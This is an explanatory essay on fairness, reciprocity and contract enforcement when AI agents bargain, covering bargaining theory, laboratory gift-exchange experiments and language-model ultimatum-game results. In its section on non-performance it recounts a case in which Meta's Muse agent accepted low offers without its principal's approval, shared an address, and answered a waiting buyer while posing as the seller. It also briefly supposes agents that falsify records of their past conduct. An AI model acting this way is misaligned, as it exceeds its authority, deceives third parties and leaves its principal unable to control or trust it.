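# Fairness and reciprocity in bargaining and contract performance by AI agents

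## Contracts, bargaining and breach: the basic ideas

In bargaining, two parties decide how to share the gain from a deal. A contract records what they agreed and what each must then do. Economists and lawyers have long studied both, nearly always assuming that the negotiators are human. But firms and consumers have begun to hand bargaining, and some contract performance, to software.

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal for a person or firm, called its principal. Today it usually runs on a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Under the criteria of *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of systems in use, an agent can do most of its work alone, relies on its principal for critical decisions, and can plan its way towards a goal as broad as making money. Such goals quickly lead to buying and selling.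 Meta's agent Muse, which shops for its users, reached the top of the App Store in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts for companies. A large company has many suppliers whose contracts are too small to justify a human negotiator's time. As *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out, an agent can bargain with all of them, though its systematic errors then spread across all of them too. When sellers also use agents, the agents bargain with each other. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulates this for consumer goods, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tried it with its own staff and their belongings in *Project Deal* (2026).

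How agents should behave when they negotiate with each other is unsettled. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers bargain. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarizes the report, saying the company wants to know how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. A fuller account, *AI帮你讨价还价？* (凤凰网, 2026), mentions work on norms for negotiation between models, including how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other agent. The Financial Times report relies on anonymous sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

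### One delivery and its price

Most of what follows uses one example. A buyer wants a delivery that is worth 100 to it, and the seller can make the delivery at a cost of 60. If they fail to agree, the buyer goes without and the seller stays idle, so each gets 0. A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. The surplus is the total gain to both parties from the deal, compared with no deal, which here is 100 − 60 = 40.

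Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off, and the price decides who gets how much of the 40. At a price p the buyer gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 60. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among such deals, now known as the Nash bargaining solution: take the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their outside options. Here that means choosing p to make

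(100 − p) × (p − 60)

as large as possible. The two gains always add up to 40, so write them as 20 + x and 20 − x. Their product is 400 − x², which is largest when x is 0. Each side gains 20 and the price is 80. At a price of 70 or 90 the product falls to 300.

Maximizing the sum of the parties' gains would not settle the price, because the sum is 40 at every price. Nash argued that a reasonable rule should meet four conditions: it wastes nothing, treats parties in identical positions identically, does not depend on the units used to measure each party's gain, and gives the same answer when deals it would not have chosen are removed. Only maximizing the product of the gains meets all four. Later theorists objected to the last condition and built other rules without it, but the main alternatives also give a price of 80 in an example as symmetrical as this one.

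Nearly the same split can also be derived without appealing to fairness. Suppose the parties take turns making offers, and the delay after each rejection reduces the value of the surplus by a tenth. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that two fully rational, equally patient bargainers will then agree at once, and whoever makes the first offer will get slightly more. If the buyer goes first, it gets about 21 of the 40. The faster the offers follow one another, the closer the split is to equal.

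The price depends heavily on the outside option. Suppose a second buyer offers the seller 76. The seller can now gain 16 without the first buyer, so a deal with the first buyer adds only 24 to what the two could get separately. Nash's rule splits the 24 equally, and the price rises to 88, although the delivery's cost and value have not changed. Some will call 88 the fair price in the new situation, and others will say that the seller just has more bargaining power. The Nash solution cannot settle this disagreement, because it takes the outside options as given, however the parties came by them.

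*When LLM Agents Negotiate* distinguishes three effects an agent can have on the surplus of 40, from its principal's point of view. The agent can create value by reaching a deal, transfer value to the other side, as a buyer's agent does when it pays 90 but could have paid 80, or destroy value by dragging out the talks. It can also harm its own side by accepting terms worse than no deal, such as a sale at 55.

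Delegating the bargaining adds another way to lose value. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) recall the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that a party can gain by sending a representative whose incentives differ from its own. The best representative is usually less desperate for agreement than the principal. This tactic has limits with human representatives because nobody can choose another person's desires, but a principal can, at least in principle, set an AI agent's quite freely. Each side then has a reason to send a stubborn agent, which Hadfield and Koh call a possible race to the bottom. If the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than 75 and the seller's refuses to take less than 85, they cannot agree on a price, and the whole surplus of 40 is lost.

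### Terms, performance and failure

So far the example has ended once the two sides agree. People tend to use the word "fair" for three separate questions about a deal: whether the terms are fair, whether each side performs (does what the contract requires), and what one side may do if the other does not. Fair terms and performance do not always go together. A seller pushed down to a price of 61 may still deliver exactly what was promised, and one who got a generous 95 may take the money and deliver nothing.

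Non-performance is any failure to do what a contract requires, whether deliberate or not. It is a breach only if neither the contract nor the law excuses it. A seller that fails to deliver because its warehouse burned down has not performed, but whether it has committed a breach depends on what the contract and the law provide about fires.

An AI agent ran into these problems during a keyboard sale in Toronto in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) retells the Guardian's account. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, had listed the keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle the messages. A buyer named Usman agreed a price with what he took to be Robb, received an address and travelled there with his wife and daughter. When he texted that he had arrived, he got the reply "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, so he left after 20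 minutes. An hour later he received an apology for missing him. Robb knew nothing about the exchange. He also told the Guardian that Muse had accepted lowball offers without asking him.

The low offers concern the terms of the deal, while the undelivered keyboard is non-performance, followed only by an apology from a program posing as Robb, its principal. It is harder to say whether there was a breach. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* attributes the incident to a standing message setting, although Robb had expected another approval step before any visit. When the story broke, Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, thought it unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. Under the ordinary rules on agents, as Hadfield and Koh summarise them, a principal is bound by what its agent did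 within its actual or apparent authority, so if Muse had that authority, Robb had sold a keyboard and failed to hand it over.

### Why contracts have gaps

The confusion over Robb's setting is a small example of a general problem. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every situation that might arise, but nearly all real contracts are incomplete, meaning that they leave some situations open. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example of a contract that looks complete: 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably did not mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

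Some gaps in a contract exist because the parties did not foresee an event, such as a hurricane. Others are left deliberately to save money. A contingency clause, a term that says what happens if a named event occurs, takes thought and drafting time, and it makes no sense to spend 50 on lawyers for a deal with a surplus of 40. Disputes also cost money, and a longer contract gives the parties more to dispute. The parties may also leave out things they know about because no outsider could check them later. For example, a buyer may care whether the seller's driver took reasonable care on the road but have no way to prove to a court that he did not.

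Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that leaving a gap can be the better choice even when the parties could fill it. The parties may expect to know more next month and prefer to renegotiate then, or to leave the matter to a judge who will know how things turned out. A gap can also be strategic. Suppose the seller in the example knows that its van is unreliable. The seller would benefit from a clause on late delivery, but asking for one would reveal the problem to the buyer, who would then want a lower price. So the seller doesn't ask, and the contract has no clause on lateness.

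By making drafting faster and cheaper, AI should shrink the gaps in contracts that come from the cost of writing, but it does little for those that come from hidden facts or strategy. Agents also add a gap, because an agent works under two incomplete agreements at once, the contract with the other party and the instructions from its principal. Hadfield and Koh compare the instructions to a contract because designers and users cannot spell out what they want in every case, so nobody can be sure what the agent is really pursuing. For example, "Answer messages about my keyboard" leaves open whether the agent may agree to a price or give out an address.

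### Why a seller would deliver

Suppose the contract has no gaps that matter. The price is 80, the buyer pays in advance, and delivery is due on Friday. Delivering would cost the seller 60 and leave it with 20, while not delivering would leave it with all 80. Not delivering would be unilateral defection, in which one party fails to perform although the other has performed so far. A seller that cares only about money and has nothing to fear afterwards will defect. A buyer who expects this will not pay, so a deal worth 40 never happens.

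The same problem arises if the seller delivers first, because the buyer then holds goods worth 100 and saves 80 by not paying. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern in much of economic life, where one side bears its costs early and the benefits come late. They give the example of someone who pays a contractor for a house that will take more than a year to build.

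The oldest remedy is to deal again. Let the buyer order one delivery every round at 80, and let it follow a simple policy of conditional compliance: it pays as long as the seller has delivered, and if the seller ever fails, it never buys again. The seller now has something to lose, namely its profit of 20 in every future round. To compare that with 60 today, future money needs a price in today's terms. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is what one unit of profit in the next round is worth now. It is low if the seller is impatient, and also if there is a good chance that no next round will come. A profit of 20 is then worth 20d if it comes one round from now, 20d² if it comes two rounds from now, and so on. The whole stream adds up to

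20d + 20d² + 20d³ + … = 20 × d/(1 − d).

The seller delivers if what it would save is no more than what it would lose:

60 ≤ 20 × d/(1 − d).

Multiplying out gives 60 − 60d ≤ 20d, or 60 ≤ 80d, so d ≥ 0.75. If d is 0.9, future profits are worth 180 and the seller does better by performing. If d is 0.5, they are worth 20 and the seller takes the 60. If the seller discounts future profits only because the relationship may end, a d of 0.75 means it can expect three more rounds on average, and three profits of 20 just cover the 60.

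In symbols, the condition is d ≥ cost/price, where d is the discount factor, so fair terms make performance more likely. At a price of 70 the seller needs a discount factor of at least 0.86. At 62 it needs 0.97, which means that it must be almost sure of the next order. A buyer's agent that pushes the price down to 62 is therefore promised 18 more of the surplus, but the seller has very little reason to keep that promise. If the seller delivers first, the risk is that the buyer won't pay. The buyer then needs a d of at least price/100, so a high price makes its payment less certain. In both cases, the party that performs last needs a decent share of the surplus. Even an agent that is wholly loyal to its principal therefore has a reason to bargain moderately, at least where it pays in advance and only the prospect of future business holds the other side to the bargain.

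The parties can also reduce the temptation to breach. If the seller delivers in four parts, each costing 15 to supply, and the buyer pays 20 just before each one, the seller can save at most 15 by defaulting at the final step, and a discount factor of 0.43 is enough to make delivery worthwhile. Builders ask for payment in stages for much the same reason, since it limits what they can lose if the client doesn't pay.

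The argument rests on three demanding assumptions. First, the two sides must not both know which round is the last. If they know the tenth delivery is the last, the seller will not make it, so the buyer will not pay for it. The seller then loses no future business by skipping the ninth, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. Second, the buyer must be able to tell that the seller failed. Third, the buyer must recognise the seller when they next meet, which is where AI agents may differ most from people. Wyse and colleagues note that anyone can start and stop agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting name to protect, and its promises may not be credible. This worry seems strongest when no known firm stands behind the agent, since the buyer could otherwise remember the firm.

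People keep their contracts for reasons besides future business with the same party. Reputation matters even between strangers, since a seller that keeps the buyer's 80 without delivering may lose other buyers who hear of it. Courts can order the party in breach to pay damages, which takes away what it hoped to save. Automatic execution removes the choice to breach, for instance through code that holds the buyer's 80 and releases it when the goods arrive. People can also internalize a norm of keeping promises, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that legal scholars in the sociological tradition have always counted guilt and shame among the sanctions for breaking a contract.

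Most of these supports depend on others being able to identify the party. A firm must register before it can sue or be sued, and credit ratings would be useless if debtors could change their names overnight. Hadfield and Koh find that nothing equivalent exists yet for AI agents. One remedy would be to require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or firm who is legally responsible for what it does. But the law is reluctant to hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an agent with a very general instruction may do much that its principal did not foresee. Another remedy would be to treat agents somewhat like corporations, so that they could be sued in their own name, but they would then need assets that a court could seize. An agent might also erase or falsify records of its past conduct, and even if the records are accurate, someone has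 to decide whether one accidental violation should permanently exclude an agent from the market.

Agents may have an advantage over people if they can check in advance whether the other side will perform. Hadfield and Koh point to theoretical work on programs that can read each other's source code before they act. A buyer's program could pay in advance only if the seller's code shows that it will deliver, so in these models even parties who will meet only once can cooperate. This requires code that the reader can understand, but the neural networks inside today's agents are largely opaque, even to the companies that train them.

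## How people keep and enforce contracts in laboratory markets

A seller who already has the buyer's money and will never meet the buyer again gains by not delivering. Since the early 1990s, economists have put people in this position in anonymous laboratory experiments with real money, and many of them deliver anyway. The usual explanation is reciprocity, meaning that people reward kind treatment and punish unkind treatment even when doing so costs them money. The experiments test how much contract performance reciprocity can secure without a court, and what else is needed.

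### Wages for effort that nobody can enforce

Most of these experiments set up a small labour market, in which a worker's effort takes the place of delivery. In *Reciprocity as a Contract Enforcement Device* (Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Gächter, 1997), a firm offers a wage and names the effort it wants, on a scale from 0.1 to 1. Workers outnumber firms, and the first worker to accept gets the job. The worker then chooses an effort and receives the wage regardless. The firm earns 100 times the effort, minus the wage. An effort of 0.1 costs the worker nothing, and the cost rises to 18 for an effort of 1.

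Suppose the firm offers 50 and asks for an effort of 0.7, which costs the worker 10. If the worker complies, the firm earns 20 and the worker earns 40. If the worker does the minimum, the worker keeps all 50 and the firm loses 40. Selfish workers would do the minimum, so a firm that expected this would offer a wage of 1, earning 9 itself and leaving the worker with 1. Firms offered much more than that, workers earned about 35 on average, and higher wages brought more effort. Even so, workers gave less effort than they had agreed to in 83 percent of trades.

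The treatments differed in who could reciprocate. In one, neither side could, and in another, only workers could, through their effort. In a third, firms could too. After seeing a worker's effort, the firm could spend 1 to raise or lower the worker's earnings by 2.5. A selfish firm would never do this, because it would not meet the same worker again. But firms punished 68 percent of the workers who fell short of what they had promised and rewarded 70 percent of those who exceeded it. Workers seem to have expected this, since they fell short in 26 percent of trades, compared with 83 percent when only workers could reciprocate, and gave extra in 38 percent, compared with 3 percent. The two sides together earned about 40 percent more, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

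When only the workers could respond, Fehr and colleagues found that the effect of reciprocity depended on the details of the money incentives. For example, *Reciprocity and economics* (Fehr and Gächter, 1998) describes a version in which the contract could include a fine for a worker caught shirking. Under the largest fine allowed, a selfish worker would do best by choosing an effort of 0.2, twice the minimum. Yet average effort was lower with fines than without them at every level of generosity. Fehr and Gächter suspect that the threat of a fine created an atmosphere of distrust.

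Later work has cast some doubt on this reading. Gächter and co-authors statistically separated the effect of incentives on wages from their effect on how workers responded to a given wage. They found that incentives crowded out voluntary cooperation mostly because firms offered lower wages, while workers' response to a given wage changed little. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson similarly found that employers who could punish offered less, relying on the threat of punishment instead, and cooperation often fell. Punishment raised cooperation only when it was both severe and publicly announced in advance, and it did so through ordinary incentives. The firms that did so well in the 1997 experiment could reward as well as punish, which may explain part of the difference.

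Reciprocity also gives firms a reason to reject low wage offers. Fehr and Gächter report an experiment by Fehr and Falk in which workers could underbid each other and standard theory predicted a competitive wage of 20. When the experimenter fixed the workers' effort, firms accepted the low bids and wages stayed close to 20. When workers chose their own effort, firms mostly rejected the low bids, and from the fourth round wages rose even further above 20. Paying more was profitable because workers responded with more effort. For the same reason, a buyer who pays in advance has reason to distrust a price of 62 for a delivery that costs the seller 60, even if there will be no future orders.

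### Partners who can walk away

Traders in these markets were strangers who met only once. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, studied what happens when traders can choose to meet again. Seven firms and ten workers traded for 15 rounds, with effort now on a scale from 1 to 10. In the first market, the experimenters enforced the effort specified in the contract. In the second, nobody enforced it, but traders kept the same identification numbers, so a firm could make a private offer to a worker it had liked. In the third, nobody enforced effort and the numbers changed every round, so traders could not recognise each other.

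Without enforcement, average effort was about 7 where traders could recognise each other and only a little above 3 where they could not. Firms that could recognise workers stopped hiring lazy ones and kept making private offers to good ones. Successful pairs shared the gains generously, and their workers put in high effort from the start. Brown and colleagues compare the result to "a collection of bilateral trading islands".

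When contracts were enforced, firms made their offers publicly, most trades took place only once, and traders did not care whom they dealt with. Firms also no longer shared the surplus generously. Enforcement secured performance without the workers' goodwill, and jobs were scarce, so firms had no reason to leave workers much of the surplus. In the market without enforcement, fair terms helped secure performance, as the seller's profit of 20 on each future order did.

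Everyone knew, however, that the fifteenth round was the last. If all the workers had been selfish and everyone had known it, reasoning backwards from the last round would have led them to give only the minimum effort in every round. This seems not to have happened because some workers reciprocate even when there are no later rounds. A selfish worker who passes for one of them gets good offers, and so has a reason to work hard until near the end. In this way, a minority of fair people can make selfish people behave well for a long time. Fehr and Gächter point out that selfish people can also lead reciprocal ones to act selfishly.

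Workers outnumbered jobs, so the fear of unemployment might explain the high effort. *Competition and Relational Contracts* (2008) tested a market with more jobs than workers, where a dismissed worker could easily find another firm. Lasting relationships still formed, and effort was still significantly higher than in a market where such relationships were impossible. But the power to end a relationship clearly matters. When Falk, Huffman and MacLeod introduced barriers to dismissal in *Institutions and Contract Enforcement*, workers performed much worse. Firms then relied more on one-off hiring, and relationships tended to be either very short or very long.

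### What each side feels entitled to

Reciprocity requires some idea of what counts as kind or unkind treatment. A wage of 50 seems generous to someone who expected 30 but insulting to someone who expected 70. Oliver Hart and John Moore, in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), proposed that the contract sets these expectations. After signing, each party compares what it gets with the best result the contract allowed. A party that gets less feels cheated and responds by shading, or giving the least the contract allows. For example, a seller might deliver on time but pack the goods carelessly or refuse to answer questions. No court can punish this, because the seller has done everything a court could check.

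This creates a trade-off between fixed and flexible prices. In the earlier example, the delivery is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60, but now the cost may rise to 85 before the delivery date. With a fixed price of 80, the parties have nothing to argue about if the cost stays at 60. But if it rises to 85, the seller refuses to deliver, and the parties lose the surplus of 15 that the delivery would still have produced.

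They could instead agree on a range from 80 to 90 and settle the exact price later. The delivery then takes place either way, but someone will be disappointed. If the cost stays at 60, the buyer hopes to pay 80 and the seller hopes to get 90. At a price p, the buyer is disappointed by p − 80 and the seller by 90 − p, which add up to 10 whatever the price. Suppose each party shades enough to reduce the other's payoff by half of its own disappointment. Shading then destroys 5. If the cost rises to 85, only prices from 85 to 90 are possible, so the total disappointment is 5 and shading destroys 2.5.

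Let q be the probability of the high cost. The expected losses are

fixed price: 15q

price range: 5(1 − q) + 2.5q = 5 − 2.5q

The fixed price is better when 15q is less than 5 − 2.5q, or when q is below 2/7 (about 29 percent). If costs are more uncertain than that, the flexible contract is better despite the bad feeling it causes. In a model without shading, the flexible contract would always be at least as good. Hart and Moore's theory offers a reason why many firms sign rigid contracts even where more flexible terms would cost nothing to write.

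Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested the theory in an experiment published in 2011. Sellers competed for contracts, and buyers chose between a fixed price and a price range. Under a range, the buyer set the price after learning the seller's cost, and the seller then chose normal or low quality. Low quality hurt the buyer considerably and cost the seller slightly more, so the seller had no financial reason to choose it. When costs were low, sellers chose low quality in about 6 percent of trades at a fixed price and about 25 percent of trades with a range, even though buyers with a range paid more on average.

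Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2009), in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, found that a contract no longer acts as a reference point when its terms do not come from a competitive market. One plausible reason is that people see an imposed price as the other side's choice, but blame nobody for a price set by competition. If so, fixing the price does little to prevent resentment between two parties who have no one else to deal with.

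In that situation people may look at costs instead. MacLeod (2007), in *Can Contract Theory Explain Social Preferences?*, presents a rule that he developed with Lorne Carmichael. Suppose the seller has already spent 60 making goods that nobody else wants. The money is gone whether or not there is a deal, so the two sides are now bargaining over the full 100. Splitting that equally gives a price of 50, and a seller who foresees this never makes the goods. Under MacLeod's rule each side first gets back what it has spent, and they share the rest equally:

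60 + (100 − 60)/2 = 80

This is also the price that Nash's rule gives if the parties bargain before the seller has spent anything. MacLeod connects the rule with a 1986 survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Respondents accepted price rises that reflected higher costs, even for snow shovels already on the shelf when the cost of shovels went up. They objected to a shop that charged more for shovels after a snowstorm. By this standard, a seller whose costs have risen may ask for more, but one who raises the price to 88 because a second buyer has appeared should expect resentment.

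### How much honesty a long relationship needs

Most of these experiments had no courts, and participants often knew when the relationship would end. MacLeod uses a simple model to ask how much honesty cooperation requires under these conditions. A buyer and a seller trade for a fixed number of rounds. In each round the buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the buyer has all the bargaining power and the seller never earns more than it would by not trading. A party that breaks its promise loses future trade and feels some remorse, modeled as a small loss of utility.

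For example, suppose quality q costs the seller q and is worth 20√q to the buyer. The best quality is then 100, which is worth 200 to the buyer and creates a surplus of 100 per round. Suppose also that remorse feels like a loss of 4 and that there are ten rounds.

Suppose first that the buyer pays in advance. In the last round the seller will deliver quality of at most 4, because anything better costs more than the remorse. The buyer therefore pays 4 for quality of 4, which gives a surplus of 40 − 4 = 36. Since the seller earns no profit in the last round, the threat of losing that trade can't induce it to deliver more in the round before, and the same limit applies in every earlier round. The total surplus over ten rounds is 360, out of a possible 1,000.

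If the buyer instead pays after delivery, the buyer's honesty matters rather than the seller's. In the last round, the seller can again trust the buyer to pay a bill of at most 4, and the buyer gains 36. In the ninth round, a buyer that refused to pay would suffer remorse of 4 and lose the 36 from the last round, because the seller would quit. It will therefore pay up to 40. Quality of 40 is worth about 126 to the buyer, so it gains about 86 in that round. In the eighth round, the buyer would lose 4 + 36 + 86 = 126 by cheating, which is more than enough to make it pay for the best quality. The same holds in all the earlier rounds. The total surplus is about 922.

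The same small dislike of breaking promises thus supports very little cooperation under one payment schedule and almost full cooperation under the other. The difference comes from who performs last. The buyer collects all the future gains here, so the threat of losing them can deter the buyer from breaking the contract, but not the seller. Remorse is still essential, because without it nobody would perform in the last round, and cooperation would then fail in the earlier rounds too. But it only has to be large enough to secure performance in the last round.

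In this model cooperation is high at first and falls towards the end. MacLeod finds the same pattern in a laboratory labour market that he ran with Falk and Huffman, in which firms could pay a bonus after the work. Efficiency there stays fairly flat and then dips. Some models of reputation predict the opposite, with trade starting small and growing as the parties learn whom they can trust. A match with one experiment is weak evidence for remorse in particular, because selfish workers who imitate fair ones until near the end could produce a similar dip.

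### What firms do with real contracts

Businesses often act as if they had no courts to turn to. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, from 43 companies and six law firms, for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). He found that businesses planned some important deals carefully but left many routine ones legally vague. A buyer would send an order form with printed conditions, the seller would reply with a form that contradicted them, and both would go ahead with the deal. One maker of packaging materials checked its records from the mid-1950s and found that roughly 60 to 75 percent of its orders lacked a binding agreement on the terms.

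When something went wrong, firms usually settled it by telephone, often without mentioning the contract or a lawsuit. One businessman explained that "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to do business again. Macaulay's respondents thought firms should honour their commitments and stand behind their products. They also wanted repeat orders and a good reputation. Some felt insisting on a detailed contract showed a lack of trust and turned a cooperative venture into a hostile one.

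Macaulay called his study preliminary, and interviews cannot separate the norm of keeping one's word from the hope of more business. But his interviews do suggest that the laboratory results are not just products of the laboratory. Fehr and Gächter find a parallel in employment, where managers told the economist Truman Bewley that workers have too many chances to take advantage of an employer for threats to motivate them well. The managers avoided wage cuts in recessions partly because workers would take them as an insult.

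### Small stakes, students and reputations

Most laboratory subjects were students playing for modest sums, so they might have been generous because it cost them little. Fehr and Gächter describe an attempt to test this in Russia, where Fehr and Tougareva ran gift-exchange games in which one group earned about three months' income in two hours and another played for a tenth as much. The higher stakes had no detectable effect on how often or how strongly people reciprocated. Experiments in Indonesia gave a similar result for the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing.

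Many people do not reciprocate, however. In the one-shot experiments that Fehr and Gächter review, between 40 and a little over 60 percent of people reciprocated, while 20 to 30 percent behaved entirely selfishly. Reciprocity can also fade over time. Gneezy and List reported in 2006 that students who unexpectedly received a higher wage for entering library data worked faster than those on the normal wage for the first 90 minutes, but not noticeably faster after that. A laboratory task that takes a minute may therefore overstate the effect of a generous wage on a job that lasts for months.

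A more serious rival explanation is that people who look fair are only building a reputation. This cannot account for the one-shot games, where nobody could learn who had done what, but it explains a good deal in repeated games. *Reputation or Reciprocity?* compares the same gift-exchange game played once and played repeatedly. People reciprocated in both versions, but more strongly in the repeated one, where some only imitated reciprocity. In another experiment, workers who faced unemployment and visible track records became more likely to reward a kind manager, while workers without such worries rewarded kindness and punished unkindness about equally. The figures from Brown and colleagues fit an explanation that combines fairness and reputation. Effort in the market without recognisable partners was well above the minimum of 1, but it more than doubled once traders could build relationships.

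The broad pattern of gift exchange has held up in later work, including the reanalysis by Gächter and co-authors. Lasting, self-enforcing relationships seem less universal. When participants in Ghana played a similar employment game on tablets, researchers found no evidence of conditional reciprocity or relational contracting. Some workers gave very little effort, and employers could have punished them by lowering their next offers but did not, so workers ended up with most of the profits. In game theory, such punishment can work, but whether people carry it out seems to depend on what they have learned to expect from each other.

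### Which results depend on emotion

Some of these mechanisms should work for an AI agent that feels nothing. An agent that looks ahead will respond to the threat of losing the next order and to a court that enforces the contract. It can also calculate whether paying after delivery or in advance is safer in a given relationship. But a market where agents can change their names at will would be closer to the anonymous market, where effort was a little above 3 even though human reciprocity supported it.

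People's willingness to punish a stranger at their own expense probably involves emotion, as do gratitude for a generous wage, remorse over a broken promise and the resentment behind shading. A program may not have these motives or act as if it did. Without them, cooperation between two agents that care only about money can unravel backward from a known last round.

Agents that felt no resentment, and so did not shade, would have little reason to fix prices rigidly. They could safely leave a price open until they knew the costs. But shading also protects people, because a seller who may turn uncooperative is harder to exploit. If a seller's agent never shaded, a buyer's agent could push it down to a price of 61 and still receive the same careful service, provided the contract or the prospect of future business secured delivery.

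Designers could also deliberately give agents some of these dispositions. In MacLeod's model, remorse is an amount that a party subtracts from its payoff when it breaks a promise, and a designer could in principle train an agent to behave as if it did the same. MacLeod sees human honesty as partly the result of deliberate effort. He describes oaths and seals as attempts to create a sense of obligation, and notes that parents teach their children to keep promises as a matter of principle. It may be harder to convince the other party that the training worked, since the agent's principal would gain from an agent that behaves honestly in every round except the last.

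Language models complicate the comparison because they learn from text by people who feel gratitude and resentment. They may reproduce those reactions without having the feelings, and only experiments on the models can show whether they reproduce them. When people deal with AI agents, the human results still apply directly to the people. For example, a person who has agreed to sell can still pack the goods carelessly if the buyer's agent reopens the price.

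## How language models divide money in the ultimatum game

Economists use the ultimatum game to test whether someone will give up money to refuse an unfair deal, and they have begun to try it on language models. A proposer suggests how to divide some money, and a responder either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. They play once and do not haggle. In the delivery example, the buyer would name a single price and the seller could only accept or reject it.

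A responder who cares only about money will accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knows this will offer as little as possible. People rarely play this way. Proposers offer slightly more than 40 percent of the money on average, and half is the most common offer, according to the meta-analyses that *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) uses as its human baseline. *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2000) reports that, across hundreds of experiments, responders rejected offers of less than 20 percent of the money between 40 and 60 percent of the time.

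Rejections are better evidence of fairness than offers, because a responder who rejects an offer loses money and gets nothing in return. A proposer may offer half because it is fair, or because the responder might reject anything lower. People offer substantially less in the dictator game, where the responder can't reject, so fear of rejection must explain part of their generosity in the ultimatum game. In an experiment by Suleiman, a rejection destroyed only part of the money, and proposers offered more when that part was larger.

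### Envy, guilt and the lowest acceptable offer

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula for inequality aversion, a dislike of receiving less than others and a weaker dislike of receiving more. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the first player's utility is

U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0)

Here a is the weight on envy and b is the weight on guilt. b is never greater than a, and it is below 1, so no player would destroy their own money just to stop being ahead.

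Suppose the sum is 1 and the responder is offered a share s of less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s. Accepting gives the responder a utility of s − a(1 − 2s), and rejecting gives 0, so the responder accepts if

s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s ≥ a/(1 + 2a).

A responder with an envy weight of a = 0 accepts any offer. The lowest acceptable share is a quarter when a = 1/2 and a third when a = 1. A seller with a = 1 would insist on at least a third of the surplus of 40, and so would refuse to deliver for less than about 73. The threshold stays below one half however large a becomes, so no responder rejects an equal split.

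The same formula predicts what proposers do. Giving away one more unit costs the proposer 1 but narrows the gap by 2, which reduces guilt by 2b. If b is above 1/2, the proposer offers half even when the responder cannot reject. If b is below 1/2, the proposer offers the least the responder will accept. No proposer in this model offers more than half, because doing so would leave the proposer with less money and add envy.

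### What else the proposer could have offered

This formula counts only the final amounts. Other theories hold that people respond to intentions, and treat an offer as unkind if the proposer could easily have made a better one. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this with a version of the game in which the proposer chose between two divisions. One always gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and the experimenters varied the other.

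About 44 percent of responders rejected 8/2 when the proposer could have chosen 5/5 instead. About 27 percent rejected it when the only alternative was 2/8, which would have left the proposer far behind, about 18 percent when the proposer had no choice, and about 9 percent when the alternative was 10/0. Under the formula, responders reject a fifth of the money if their envy weight is above 1/3 and accept it otherwise, so the four rates should have been the same. Unequal amounts seem to bother some people even when nobody chose them, but the increase from 18 to 44 percent looks like a reaction to the proposer's choice.

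People also seem to care about exact equality. According to *The relevance of equal splits in ultimatum games* (2001), proposers made fair offers less often when the experimenters replaced an exactly equal split with a nearly equal one. If people's dislike of inequality grew gradually with its size, such a small change should have barely affected their offers. The result is easier to explain if people follow a rule of splitting equally and feel freer to make unfair offers when they can't follow it exactly.

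Agents that followed these theories would bargain differently. A seller's agent that disliked only the unequal split would refuse a price of 68 from any buyer. One that also considered the buyer's intentions might accept 68 from a buyer that could not pay more, but refuse it from one that could.

### Offers from six models

Araujo and Uhlig played the ultimatum game with six language models. Five ran on an ordinary laptop and the sixth was GPT-5 mini, so none was among the strongest of its time. The sum to divide was an imaginary $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. They asked the model either to decide for itself or to advise a person, and described the other player as a person or as another AI. They repeated each combination about 50 times, giving the model no memory of earlier rounds, and asked for a reason with every answer. In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share the model would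 accept.

| Model | Average offer (% of the sum) | Average lowest acceptable share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three patterns: a selfish one close to the theoretical prediction, a human-like one with fairly even splits, and an altruistic one in which the model gives away well over half. The same model could switch patterns when the prompt changed, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3's average of 44 percent resembles the human-like pattern, but it gave away about 92 percent of $10 when deciding for itself against another AI and about 20 percent when advising a person.

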